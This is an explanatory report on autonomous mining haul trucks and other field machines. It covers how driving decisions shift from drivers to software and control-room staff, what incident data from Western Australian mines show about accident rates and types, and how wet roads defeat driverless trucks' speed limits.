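# Handing decisions from people to machines in autonomous mining and field vehicles: the safety problems

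## Which decisions pass from the operator to the machine?

An autonomous haul truck is a mining dump truck that carries rock from the digging face to a crusher, a stockpile or a waste dump with nobody in the cab. Software steers it, brakes it and tips its load. A site-wide control system assigns each truck its task and route, and a few people in a control room, at the mine or in a distant city, watch the fleet and intervene when needed. The trucks, control system, maps, positioning equipment and radio network together make up an autonomous haulage system. Komatsu, the Japanese equipment maker, introduced the first commercial one in 2008, according to Canadian Mining Journal. Related technology runs underground loaders, bulldozers, tractors and other field machines, meaning self-propelled working machines that stay off public roads.

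*Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) lists a payload of up to 360 tonnes for mining trucks, on top of an empty weight of more than 250. Taking the driver out means one fewer person can be hurt in an accident, and Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, judge the collision risk of driverless fleets to be markedly lower than that of driven ones. But over a shift a driver makes many small decisions about speed, grip, other people and whether to carry on, and those decisions are still needed when the cab is empty. Software now makes some of them, other people make more than one might expect, and a few are no longer made at all.

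Here, saying that a machine "decides" means only that its software selects one of several actions without a person choosing it. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a wet ramp. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Handing over a decision can lower one risk and raise another. For example, removing the driver from a truck on a wet ramp protects the driver but leaves no one there to see that the ramp is wet.

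### How many trucks there are

Most published totals for autonomous mining trucks come from one market-research company, GlobalData. It counted 1,068 trucks in May 2022, including 706 in Australia and 69 in China, according to the trade site Mining Technology. (Burgess-Limerick and colleagues round the total to 1,070.) A year later, S&P Global (2023) cited nearly 1,600. Mining Technology reported 3,832 in July 2025 and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the July 2026 total at 5,684, already above that forecast, with 3,843 of the trucks in China. Outside China, growth was steady but slower, from about 1,000 trucks to about 1,840 in four years.

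GlobalData and *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2025 Industry Research* (2025) both count "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still carry a driver. The number of trucks that run with an empty cab is therefore lower, but the difference cannot be calculated from these totals.

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous "ultra-class" truck, the largest size, in April 2026 at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States. The Chinese supplier EACON claimed more than 2,500 automated trucks in July 2026 (EACON Mining Technology, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia*, 2026). By October, it claimed more than 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks (Edstrom, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, 2026). These figures are the suppliers' own claims, and the total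 number of trucks fitted may differ from the number now at work.

Most haul trucks still have drivers. GlobalData estimated that autonomous equipment made up 4.2% of all mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, according to Mining Technology. But individual fleets have grown, and the Baishihu coal mine in China had 420 autonomous trucks in 2025.

### How an autonomous haulage system works

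The details differ between suppliers, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. People draw the roads. The control system holds a map of haul roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps, with lanes and speed limits. A control-room worker, whom some mines call the builder, keeps the map current and releases new stretches for use. The job never ends, because the roads move as the pit grows.
2. The truck establishes its position. Satellite receivers place it on the map; Mining Monthly described Rio Tinto's trucks as following pre-defined GPS courses. Water carts, graders and light vehicles that work in the same area carry receivers too, and broadcast where they are.
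3. The control system reserves a path. It gives the truck a destination and then a stretch of route, the assigned path, and it keeps other driverless trucks off that stretch. People in manned vehicles can see the path on a screen, where some sites call it the permission line. The control system also projects a boundary around each manned vehicle. If that boundary cuts across the truck's lane, the truck brakes.
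4. The truck drives the path. It compares its position with the lane, corrects small errors, and brakes hard if its body leaves the lane.
5. Sensors scan for whatever the map lacks. Laser rangefinders (LiDAR) and radar can pick up a fallen rock or a vehicle without a transmitter.
6. If the radio link fails, the truck stops. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes a case in Western Australia in which a communications trailer broke down and two trucks halted, as the site's protocol required.

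Path reservation protects only against vehicles that broadcast a position. The truck can avoid hitting a rock, a pedestrian or a visitor's pickup only if its sensors detect the obstacle and it has room to stop.

The halt after a lost signal is an example of a safe state, the condition a machine goes to when it cannot continue safely. For a haul truck, this is nearly always a braked stop. That works on a dry, level road, where a stationary truck harms nobody, but it is less reliable on a slippery slope, where a truck that brakes hard may slide.

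The operating domain is the set of conditions of place, weather, surface and traffic for which people designed and approved the machine. In July 2026, for example, six converted trucks in EACON's project at a Western Australian gold mine began running without safety drivers, but only in one pit and on the day shift. Night work is outside their domain until the site extends it. The site can enforce a time limit with a clock, but a limit on wetness is much harder to enforce because a person or system has to notice that the road has changed.

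### One haul cycle, decision by decision

A haul cycle consists of loading, travelling, giving way where routes cross, dumping and returning. The table lists the decisions a driver makes during the cycle and who or what makes each one in a typical driverless fleet. "Controller" means the control-room operator.

| Stage | What a driver decides | Who decides now | What the driver had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
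| Load | Where to stop at the excavator | The control system plans the approach; the controller and the excavator operator direct it | A view of the bucket and the ground |
| Travel | Which road to take, and whether it is open | The builder who drew and released the road; the control system | Signs, cones, the look of the road |
| Travel | What speed suits the surface | The engineer who set the limit; the controller, if someone in the pit reports a problem; the truck, once its wheels slip | Sight, feel, memory of the last trip |
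| Travel | Whether an object matters | The truck, within thresholds that engineers set | Sight and experience |
| Give way | Who goes first | The control system, between driverless trucks; the driver of any manned vehicle, who must give way | Road rules, a glance, the radio |
| Dump | Whether the tip is open and clear | The worker who locks the area from a light vehicle; the controller, when an automatic tip fails | Signal lights, people in view |
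| Return | Whether the truck feels right | Onboard sensors, for faults that engineers listed; otherwise nobody until the next inspection | Noise, vibration, smell |
| Any | When to refuse to continue | The truck, for listed triggers; the controller or site management, for weather | Any doubt at all |
| Any | When to set off again | The control system or the controller | A look around |

Speed is the decision where the change matters most, and simple mechanics show why. A truck travelling at speed *v* down a slope of angle θ, braking as hard as the grip allows, needs a distance of about

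*d* = *v*² / [2*g*(μ cos θ − sin θ)]

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction between tyre and road. Take a 7-degree ramp and a speed of 47 km/h. If μ is 0.5, the truck stops in about 23 metres. Halve μ to 0.25 and it needs about 69. The friction values are illustrative, but the slope and the speed come from an incident in Western Australia in 2017, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce from the regulator's files. An unloaded truck lost grip at its rear wheels on a ramp that somebody had overwatered to keep the dust down. It braked, left its programmed path, braked harder and slid into the bank of earth at the roadside. Engineers who examined the data concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

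That finding is correct but not very reassuring. A driver who sees a wet ramp slows down before reaching it, whereas the truck responded only after it had begun to lose grip. Its approach speed resulted from other people's earlier decisions about the road's speed limit and how much water to put on the road. The controller could have slowed the fleet, but controllers cannot see road conditions directly, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out, and depend on someone in the pit to report them.

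Drivers judge whether an object in the road matters by recognising it, and can tell a boulder from a clod of mud that the tyres will flatten. In a driverless truck, engineers settle much of this in advance, when they choose how large a sensor return must be before the truck brakes. Some designs give part of the task to learned components, which are software that developers fit to data instead of writing as rules. If the threshold is low, trucks halt for clods, and if it is high, they may drive into something that matters. Whoever sets the threshold is making a judgement for every road on the site that drivers used to make afresh for each object.

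The mine needs these figures. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), published by the state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, divides the responsibility between two groups. "System builders" should supply performance figures, including how the system responds, and tell the mine what risks remain. "System operators", chiefly the mine itself, should write that information into their safety plan and procedures. If the response time never reaches the person who designs the intersections, the builder and the mine will each have made part of the same decision without coordinating.

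Decisions about right of way can be split among even more people and systems. In August 2014 a driverless truck and a manned water cart collided at night in a Western Australian pit. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and make a loop, so that it would arrive under the excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but there were no signs or markings on the ground, and the water cart's driver, coming the other way, did not know the truck's path. The truck was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. Two drivers would settle right of way with a glance and perhaps a word on the radio. In this case it depended on whoever released the loop, the controller who used it, the control system that assigned the path, and a driver who had to read that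 path from a screen.

Some decisions, such as dumping, pass mainly from one person to another rather than to the machine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite earlier research at a mine where trucks kept tipping against a red signal after automation. When an automatic tip failed, mine control had to trigger it remotely, so a controller had to check the light that a driver would have had in view. At the same site, someone in a light vehicle had to lock an area in the control system to keep trucks away from people working there. When the person forgot, or did not press the button properly, the trucks drove in. A driver would have at least had a chance of seeing that the area was in use.

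The decision to stop passes only partly to the machine. An autonomous truck stops under predefined conditions, such as an obstacle, a breach of its lane or a lost signal, whereas a driver can refuse to go on for any reason, even one that is hard to put into words. People still decide whether rain or dust is too bad for the whole fleet to operate, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum names ceasing operations in adverse weather as one of the primary controls.

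The decision to start moving again probably deserves more attention than it receives. After the communications trailer failed, the two stranded trucks were in what the site called exception mode, braked but not shut down. Workers arrived to recover them by hand. When the light vehicles nearby were no longer active in the system, the boundaries around them disappeared, and the trucks returned to autonomous mode and drove forward. The software had a rule for when to resume but no equivalent of a driver looking around before releasing the brake.

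### Judgements that nobody makes any more

Drivers made many judgements simply because they were sitting in the truck. Nobody wrote these judgements into a job description, so nobody thought to reassign them. The table is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that every decision was reassigned.

Taking operators away from the machine weakens their ability to catch a developing fault early, because they can no longer rely on sight, hearing, touch and smell, according to the New South Wales Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020). An operator on board can smell a hot brake before it fails and feel the seat shake when a road is breaking up. Onboard sensors replace some of this, but only for faults that someone anticipated.

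Automation also leaves fewer people watching the road. One controller, whom Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote from an earlier study, recalled that a manned operation had "40 trucks drivers that can think about it". Forty drivers who pass the same soft spot all day are in effect inspecting it. In the driverless operation, a controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder. For *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), Curtin University researchers interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine about the change. As the title suggests, much of the remaining judgement has moved from the road to planning the system.

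Operators can sometimes regain a lost judgement in another form. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, people loading underground machines by remote control could not tell when the wheels were spinning, and the spinning damaged the wheels. Engineers added a slip sensor and made the wheels on the operator's display change colour. Operators also learned that the camera picture shook when the bucket touched the ground, and used this as a cue. The wheel damage was visible and expensive, so somebody looked for the cause. If the loss of a judgement leaves no such evidence, it may go unnoticed until it contributes to an accident.

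### Degrees of automation, and machines that are not trucks

How many decisions pass to the machine depends on the kind of machine. Under remote control, a person still makes every movement from outside the cab. Teleoperation works the same way, except that the person sees the work through cameras and screens. A semi-autonomous machine does part of its cycle alone and leaves the rest to a person. The international standard ISO 17757 defines autonomous mode as one in which the machine performs all the safety-critical and working functions of its defined operation without operator interaction, though a person may supply the destination or the route. A haul truck therefore counts as fully autonomous even while a human controller is telling it where to go, which is one reason the label is a poor guide to who makes which decisions.

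The NSW Resources Regulator makes a similar distinction for safety equipment. Proximity detection warns of a person or vehicle but leaves the final decision to the operator, while collision avoidance acts on the detection and brings the machine to a safe state.

The underground loader, a low machine that scoops up blasted rock and carries it to a tipping point, is usually semi-autonomous. A person in a control room fills the bucket by teleoperation, because digging into a heap of irregular rock takes continual adjustment. The loader then travels, dumps and returns by itself to the next loading point, which the person has chosen. Mines generally close the whole area to people and other vehicles, so the loader hardly ever meets traffic that might have to go first. This is much simpler than path reservation, but nobody can pass through that part of the mine while the loaders work. Speed is harder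 to judge remotely, much as it is on the surface. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that supervisors who cannot feel the road may let loaders travel fast enough to add to unplanned repairs.

In one Australian semi-autonomous bulldozer system, the operator assigns a bulldozer to a strip of ground and makes the first push by teleoperation. The machine repeats the push alone until it finishes the job or reaches the designers' limit of 12 passes, and then the operator has to reconnect.

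A farm with an autonomous tractor seldom has a control room, a builder or a fleet of vehicles that all broadcast their positions, so the farmer who sets the field boundary and the route does much of what several people do at a mine. Traffic is light, but a walker, a child or a dog can wander in from the next field. Field work also requires judgements that haulage doesn't, such as whether the soil is fit to work or the implement has clogged. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), written with the machinery trade, acknowledges Western Australia's mining code as a source.

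Forestry differs even more from mine haulage. A harvester operator chooses which tree to fell and where to drop it, works the crane, and steers between stumps over ground that may not bear the machine's weight. There is often no road to map, and each pass churns up the ground for the next. Automating a crane movement or the drive back along an existing track takes over part of this work. Choosing the tree and judging the ground are separate problems, which a haulage system mostly avoids because people build its roads before the trucks arrive.

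## Has automation reduced accidents or changed their kind?

Automation has probably both reduced accidents and changed their kind, though the evidence for a change in kind is much better than the evidence for an overall reduction. Removing drivers from the cab nearly eliminates injuries to them. It is harder to tell whether the trucks also have fewer accidents, because most of the figures come from the companies that run or sell them, and independent researchers started late. The doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) describes itself as the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine, and it appeared twelve years after the first commercial system.

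### One mine, two fleets

The fullest comparison is by Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*. They studied a Western Australian mine that changed from manned to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar, where the 2014 collision with the water cart happened. Pascoe and colleagues read 1,223 reports from the mine's incident database and kept the 998 that involved a haul truck. They coded each report by who or what was driving, what happened and the underlying hazard.

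Manual trucks had 566 of the incidents and driverless trucks had 432. Per million hours driven, manual trucks had 968 incidents and driverless trucks had 866, or about 10% fewer. This difference could be due to chance. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% fewer to 1% more incidents for driverless trucks.

The mix of incidents changed far more than the total. The bracketed figures in the table are rates per million truck hours, calculated from the study's counts and its two overall rates.

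| What happened | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Breach of a procedure | 102 (174) | 32 (64) |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 |
| Truck slid on the road | 20 (34) | Counted as lane breaches |
| Truck left its lane | No such category | 190 (381) |
| Truck detected a possible collision course | No such category | 135 (271) |
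| Everything else | 99 (169) | 39 (78) |

The fall in injuries is too large to be due to chance. Drivers had mostly hurt their backs, necks and shoulders from long hours in the seat, rough roads and the jolt of heavy rock landing in the tray. The three people injured around driverless trucks were doing jobs that automation had left to humans or had created. One was lifting a refuelling hose, another was testing a truck when its retarder (an auxiliary brake) came on suddenly, and the third put a hand into a spinning LiDAR unit that looked stationary. Failures to give way between haul trucks disappeared because the control system now reserves the road.

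The leading hazard for manual trucks was driver awareness, meaning that a driver had not noticed or understood the situation, which lay behind 140 incidents. For driverless trucks it was the condition of the haul road, with 116 incidents compared with 32 for manual trucks, and the rate per hour was roughly four times as high. Machines that tidy the ground around the excavator were also a much bigger source of incidents for driverless trucks, with 66 compared with 3 for manual trucks.

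Part of this shift comes from what each system records. When a driverless truck leaves its lane, the software registers the breach, but a driver who strays half a metre and steers back probably wouldn't think of it as an incident to report. Likewise, in many of the 135 detections of a possible collision course, the truck was working as it should. Excluding these two categories lowers the driverless rate to about 215, but that figure is too low because some of the lane breaches were trucks sliding out of control.

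### A fall of 10% or of 90%

The same study also reported a much more impressive figure, a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this fall to support their view that driverless fleets have a markedly lower collision risk. But the rate covers every kind of truck incident, including sore backs, so it is weak evidence about collisions.

The 10% figure compares the manual fleet with the driverless fleet, each over the whole period, while the 90% figure compares the whole mine, both fleets together, in its first year and its last. In principle, both could be correct. If the driverless trucks had many incidents while people were learning to run them and very few later, their average would look mediocre even though the mine ended up much safer.

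But the published numbers are inconsistent with this explanation. The site-wide rates for the five financial years were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours. Over the same period, the manual fleet averaged 968, the driverless fleet 866, and the two together 921. An average cannot be higher than every yearly rate that goes into it, so the yearly rates and the fleet rates must be based on different hours or different sets of incidents. The published numbers do not include enough information to reconcile them.

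The last year's figure is the most doubtful. Until then the rate had fallen by only 8%, so nearly all of the 90% fall depends on that figure. Pascoe and colleagues chart an increase in driverless incidents as manual ones declined. If driverless incidents rose every year, at least 86 of the 432 happened in the final year. At that year's rate of 51 per million hours, 86 incidents would take about 1.7 million truck hours, but the fleet rates imply that all the trucks together drove less than 1.1 million hours in five years.

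Both percentages are therefore weak evidence. The counts by type are more reliable because they don't depend on the hours, and no plausible correction would eliminate the drop from 136 injuries to 3. The mine may well have become much safer by 2018, but the 90% figure doesn't establish that.

### Fifty-three incidents and no rate

The Western Australian regulator publishes short "summaries for industry awareness" of incidents that mines have reported to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with surface drill rigs. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues later used the same 53 haul truck summaries.

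In the largest group, 18 incidents, a manned vehicle crossed a driverless truck's assigned path and made it brake. Seven of these ended in a collision. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads, and mechanical or electrical faults caused another ten incidents. In three cases a person was driving the truck. The rest include one-off incidents, such as a check driver accidentally switching a truck to manual mode. They also include the two stranded trucks that drove off during their recovery, which WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) covers.

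One of the 53 incidents counts in automation's favour. Lightning struck an empty truck on a ramp, and an exploding tyre damaged the deck and the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that this is better described as a serious incident that automation avoided, because a manned truck would have had someone inside.

These summaries are good evidence of how driverless trucks fail, and later sections use them for that, but they cannot show how often the trucks fail because they don't include the hours or kilometres needed to calculate a rate. The state's driverless fleet also grew enormously over those eleven years, so the count could have risen even if the risk for each truck fell. No one assembled a matching set of summaries for manual trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick therefore say that they do not know whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than manual ones. The Jimblebar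 counts suggest that they do, but those counts come from one mine and have the recording problem already described.

The counts also depend on the threshold for reporting. Jimblebar alone logged 432 driverless incidents in five financial years, while the summaries for the whole state contain 53 in more than eleven years. A mine's own database includes minor events that are never reported to the regulator. The state summaries also exclude incidents in other states, such as the autonomous truck incident at Goonyella in Queensland that Mining Monthly covered, and a 2019 collision in New South Wales in which a semi-autonomous bulldozer struck a manned excavator without injuring the operator.

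### What the companies report

Mining companies have better data than anyone else, and what they choose to publish is favourable. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near-misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. The company measured these rates itself, and one of its managers presented them to an industry forum on collision avoidance in 2023. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who cite the figures, add that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so the two groups may differ in ways other than automation.

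BHP says its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. The head of the company's Western Australian iron ore business gave investors and analysts the figure while explaining why BHP was speeding up automation, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. He also reported that events that could have killed someone fell 65% across the whole iron ore division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, a drop BHP credited only partly to automation.

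These figures may be right, since path reservation should reduce collisions, but outsiders cannot check them without knowing what the companies counted. Jimblebar's database held about 271 detections of a possible collision course per million driverless hours. That is a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate for the same sort of truck in the same state, and no difference in safety could plausibly explain it. The two companies are counting different things, and a modest change in definition could create or remove a tenfold gap.

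The suppliers measure exposure in different units. Caterpillar claims 90 million miles without a lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off a later shift), according to the industry site OpenAutonomy (2025). Komatsu reports 11.5 billion tonnes of rock moved, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). EACON Mining Technology reports 120 million kilometres but gives no accident figures in the same announcement. Converting any of these figures into truck hours would require average speeds or haul distances, which the suppliers don't provide.

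Caterpillar's claim of zero injuries in 90 million miles is the most specific of these. OpenAutonomy refers to injuries "attributed to autonomous vehicles", and it is not obvious whether that would include a technician who hurts a shoulder while refuelling a driverless truck. Even if the count is right, it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one injury in 30 million miles. Judging whether that is good would require the same figure for manned trucks.

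### Who dies in haulage accidents

The strongest argument for taking people out of cabs is that it could prevent deaths. Powered haulage, an official US category that includes trucks, loaders, locomotives and conveyors, accounted for 13 of the country's 33 mining deaths in 2025, according to government figures in KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. Nearly all of that machinery has people on or around it, so the figure is a rough baseline for manual operation, but it is too broad to measure how many deaths driverless haul trucks could prevent. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, counted 14 powered-haulage deaths in 2017 and 13 in 2018. Haul trucks were involved in six of the deaths each year.

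Bickson (2022), in a presentation of NIOSH research, classified 54 fatal haul-truck accidents in the United States between 2005 and 2021. Twenty-one involved a berm, the bank of earth along the edge of a haul road, and 12 happened at a dump point. In these accidents, which make up to 33 of the 54, the person in danger is usually the driver, who goes over the edge with the truck. Removing the driver from the cab would prevent most of these deaths, even if the truck drove no better than a person would.

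Another 13 involved pedestrians or other vehicles, including parked light vehicles with people inside and an occupied portable toilet. Removing the driver does not directly protect people in these positions, because they are still on site.

### Has a driverless machine killed anyone?

None of the investigations and incident summaries described so far records a death caused by a driverless mining machine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also searched 91,957 American incident reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, mostly because the United States had only a small share of the world's automated fleets at the time. They found no reports of injuries involving semi-autonomous underground loaders, which more than 50 mines have installed, and they partly credit the closed areas where the loaders work. But people have started loaders in a closed area while someone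 was still at another face inside it.

A record without deaths is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because deaths are rare. Pascoe and colleagues cite the regulator's count of five fatal haul-truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, or about 0.4 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that driverless trucks had done half of the state's haulage for ten years and were exactly as deadly as manned ones. We would expect about two fatal incidents, but the chance of seeing none would still be roughly one in seven.

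Recent news reports often give too little detail to show whether the record still stands. On 24 July 2026 a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of the two workers inside (Xinhua, *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, NBN News' *Investigation into death of Hunter mine worker* (2026) covered the death of a 59-year-old hit by a truck at a mine in New South Wales. Neither report mentions whether the truck had a driver, nor does KGUN 9's report on the haul-truck death at Morenci in Arizona. Most haul trucks have drivers, and a driverless one would surely have made the headline, so these trucks probably had drivers, though only the investigations can confirm it.

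China is the largest gap in the incident data. It has about two-thirds of the world's autonomous-ready trucks, by GlobalData's count, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick could obtain detailed descriptions of automation incidents only from Australia. Any claim that driverless trucks have killed nobody therefore applies only to the minority of trucks outside China, and mainly to those in Australia.

### Missing reports and chosen sites

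Under-reporting distorts the comparison in both directions. It makes manual fleets look safer than they are, because manual operations depend on people to report their own mistakes and people often don't. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection in front of a driverless truck and passed within 10 metres of it. The driver didn't stop or tell a supervisor, and the event was discovered only because someone looked at the truck's recorded data. If both vehicles had been manned, it might have gone unrecorded.

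The opposite bias arises when nobody is in the cab to be hurt. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the Jimblebar database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some truck incidents they already knew about. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless-truck incidents under "financial" impact instead. The person filling in the form may see only a repair bill when a driverless truck slides into a bank of earth. But the same slide could kill someone if a light vehicle were in the way, and safety statistics that leave it out make automation look safer than it is. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

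The choice of sites mostly biases safety comparisons in automation's favour. Companies choose where to automate, and a large mine with wide, well-kept roads and plenty of money is easier to automate and was most likely safer to begin with. Failed projects also drop out of the comparison. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that some mines had given up on semi-autonomous loaders. Following one mine through the change, as at Jimblebar, avoids comparing different sites, but anything else the mine improved in those years also gets counted as an effect of automation.

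Newer official data has not yet helped answer this question. The Western Australian regulator, WorkSafe Mines Safety, still publishes monthly summaries, and the index in its *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) runs to June 2026. The November edition dealt with vehicle accidents. The regulator's overview of trends, *Emerging patterns*, notes that light vehicles are over-represented in collisions, but it gives no rates and does not distinguish driverless trucks from manned ones. If mines had to report the hours each fleet worked and which machines in an accident had no driver, the regulator could make the comparison that companies now make themselves.

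## What happens when conditions change in ways nobody planned for?

A driverless machine can have an accident even when nothing in it is faulty, because its design relies on assumptions about the site, and the site can change. A haul truck depends on the roads being where its map shows them, on the grip its speed limits were set for, and on obstacles resembling those its object detection was designed to handle. One extra pass by a water cart can make a road too slippery for its speed limit. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, points out that safety engineers used to deal mainly with components because they could rely on a person as the final guard. With nobody in the cab, working components are not enough to keep a truck safe.

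The remedy for an unexpected condition depends on what people knew beforehand. The condition may be *undetected*, as when engineers know that roads get wet but the truck cannot tell that the road it is on is wet. It may be *out of limits*, as when the site has a rule for heavy rain but the rain arrives before anyone applies it. Or it may be *unlisted*, because nobody thought of it, or nobody thought of it in combination with something else.

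### Trucks that slid on wet roads

The truck that slid on an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h in 2017 had no data that distinguished the ramp from a dry one, so the wet surface went undetected.

In May 2018 another driverless truck slid while going down a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. In a summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, the regulator attributes the rollover to the truck sliding from wet ground onto dry. Tyres skidding sideways meet little resistance on a wet surface, but when they reach dry ground they suddenly grip, while the bulk of the truck, which sits well above them, keeps moving and tips over. A rule that treated all dry ground as safe would therefore have missed the danger of sliding onto it.

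On 16 March 2019, a fast-moving storm crossed the Jimblebar mine, and an empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. When they collided, the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27, the state regulator said in ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. Nobody was in the area. BHP had a procedure for slowing the driverless fleet but had not applied it, because the weather changed so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls until the mine had investigated and reviewed its way of working. The trucks were running again within hours, according to Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara*.

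The heavy rain at Jimblebar was an out-of-limits condition, since rain is foreseeable and BHP had a response ready. The collision also exposed a gap in path reservation, which stops the control system from assigning two trucks the same stretch of road but cannot stop a truck from sliding out of its assigned stretch. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* noted that the state's code of practice gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond its general advice to suspend operations in adverse weather.

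Eleven months later, after rain at a Western Australian open pit, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp. Nobody was at risk in either collision because both trucks were unoccupied, but anyone in a light vehicle in the same place would have been.

### How much room a truck needs

For gentle slopes, the stopping-distance formula for the wet ramp simplifies to

*d* = *v*² / [2*g*(μ − *s*)]

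where *s* is the downhill slope as a fraction, so that a 10% downgrade is 0.10. The formula leaves out reaction time, so real distances are longer. At 40 km/h it gives:

| Friction μ | Level road | 10% downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16 m | 21 m |
| 0.20 | 31 m | 63 m |
| 0.15 | 42 m | 126 m |
| 0.10 | 63 m | The truck never stops |

The slope uses up the same amount of grip whatever the surface. With μ at 0.40, a 10% ramp leaves 0.30 for braking and adds only 5 metres to the stopping distance. With μ at 0.15, it leaves 0.05 and adds 84 metres. A truck may therefore be unable to stop on a ramp whose surface would feel only greasy on the flat, and errors in estimating friction matter most when little grip is left for braking.

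The values in the table are realistic, though the lower ones describe bad roads. Tulloch and Stocker (2013), in *Safe Road System*, drew on thousands of braking tests of 108 surfaces at 18 Queensland mines. They consider a level surface safe for all vehicles when μ is above 0.45. Between 0.35 and 0.45 they advise caution for haul trucks, so 0.40 is already less than ideal. They class anything below 0.25 as hazardous for haul trucks, and the scale on their test form goes down to 0.15. However, they measured with light vehicles, and a loaded haul truck may not get quite the same grip.

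Water alone can move a road from one end of this range towards the other. A clay surface can lose up to half its friction when wet, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Excessive watering of haul-roads* (2010). Mines water their roads to keep the dust down, and a water cart that halves its speed without reducing its flow puts twice as much water on each metre. Tulloch and Stocker recorded unsafe friction at a tight curve where the cart had slowed down without reducing its flow. Some older carts have the same problem when they climb ramps. The roads therefore get the most water where trucks need the most grip. In the official Queensland analysis that Tulloch and Stocker cite, 59% of the incidents happened on ramps. Watering was the primary cause in 46% of the incidents, and rain was a factor in 8%.

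### What a driver might have noticed

A driver on the 2017 ramp might have seen the dark, shiny surface, passed the water cart on the way up, or felt a small slip near the top. At Jimblebar, a driver would have seen rain on the windscreen. MSHA's *Roadways and Dumping Locations Inspection Handbook* (2020) tells US mine inspectors to emphasise to drivers that speed limits apply only to normal conditions. It also states, as a basic rule of road design, that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see. For a driverless truck, the same speed limit applies in all conditions unless someone changes it.

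But drivers also crash on wet roads quite often. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Overwatering of roads leads to vehicle incidents* (2018) counted 20 losses of control on wet roads in 14 months, almost a third of all the losses of control that mines reported. The bulletin warns that people often discover overwatering only after something has skidded, and that drivers may not recognise a wet surface in the dark. The Jimblebar collision happened at about 11 pm. Experience matters too. Mining Monthly's *Wet road leads to overturned truck for newby operator* describes a driver with little experience of the truck who rolled it, fully laden, on a recently watered road. The site's training had not specifically covered wet roads.

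Once a truck is sliding, a driver may have little advantage over software. *What's Stopping You?* (Thompson and Tulloch, 2016) describes the main failure in wet-road accidents as the inability to regain control after losing it. But *Keep your powder dry* (Dyson) mentions a driver who kept a truck in its lane as it spun through 180 degrees on an overwatered road. Still, drivers mostly help earlier, by slowing down before the wet patch.

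Software is better at keeping to a speed limit when the limit is correct. In August 2018 a driver in Western Australia died after his loaded truck reached 79 km/h on a ramp where the mine's limit was 20 km/h. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*, the truck's electric braking could not slow it above 25 km/h on a 10% slope, and nobody had applied the service brakes. A driverless truck that held its programmed speed would not have got into that position. The trucks in the wet-road cases, however, could not detect that their programmed speed was too high.

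The NSW regulator also found that mines attributed almost all of the 20 incidents to the driver and responded with counselling or retraining, but reported nothing about the road material, slope or drainage. An autonomous truck has no driver to blame, but a finding that the truck "operated as designed", like the one from 2017, can end an investigation just as early.

### When braking makes things worse

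A tyre has a limited amount of grip, and braking and steering have to share it. If *B* and *S* are the braking and sideways forces as fractions of the weight on the tyre, then roughly

√(*B*² + *S*²) ≤ μ

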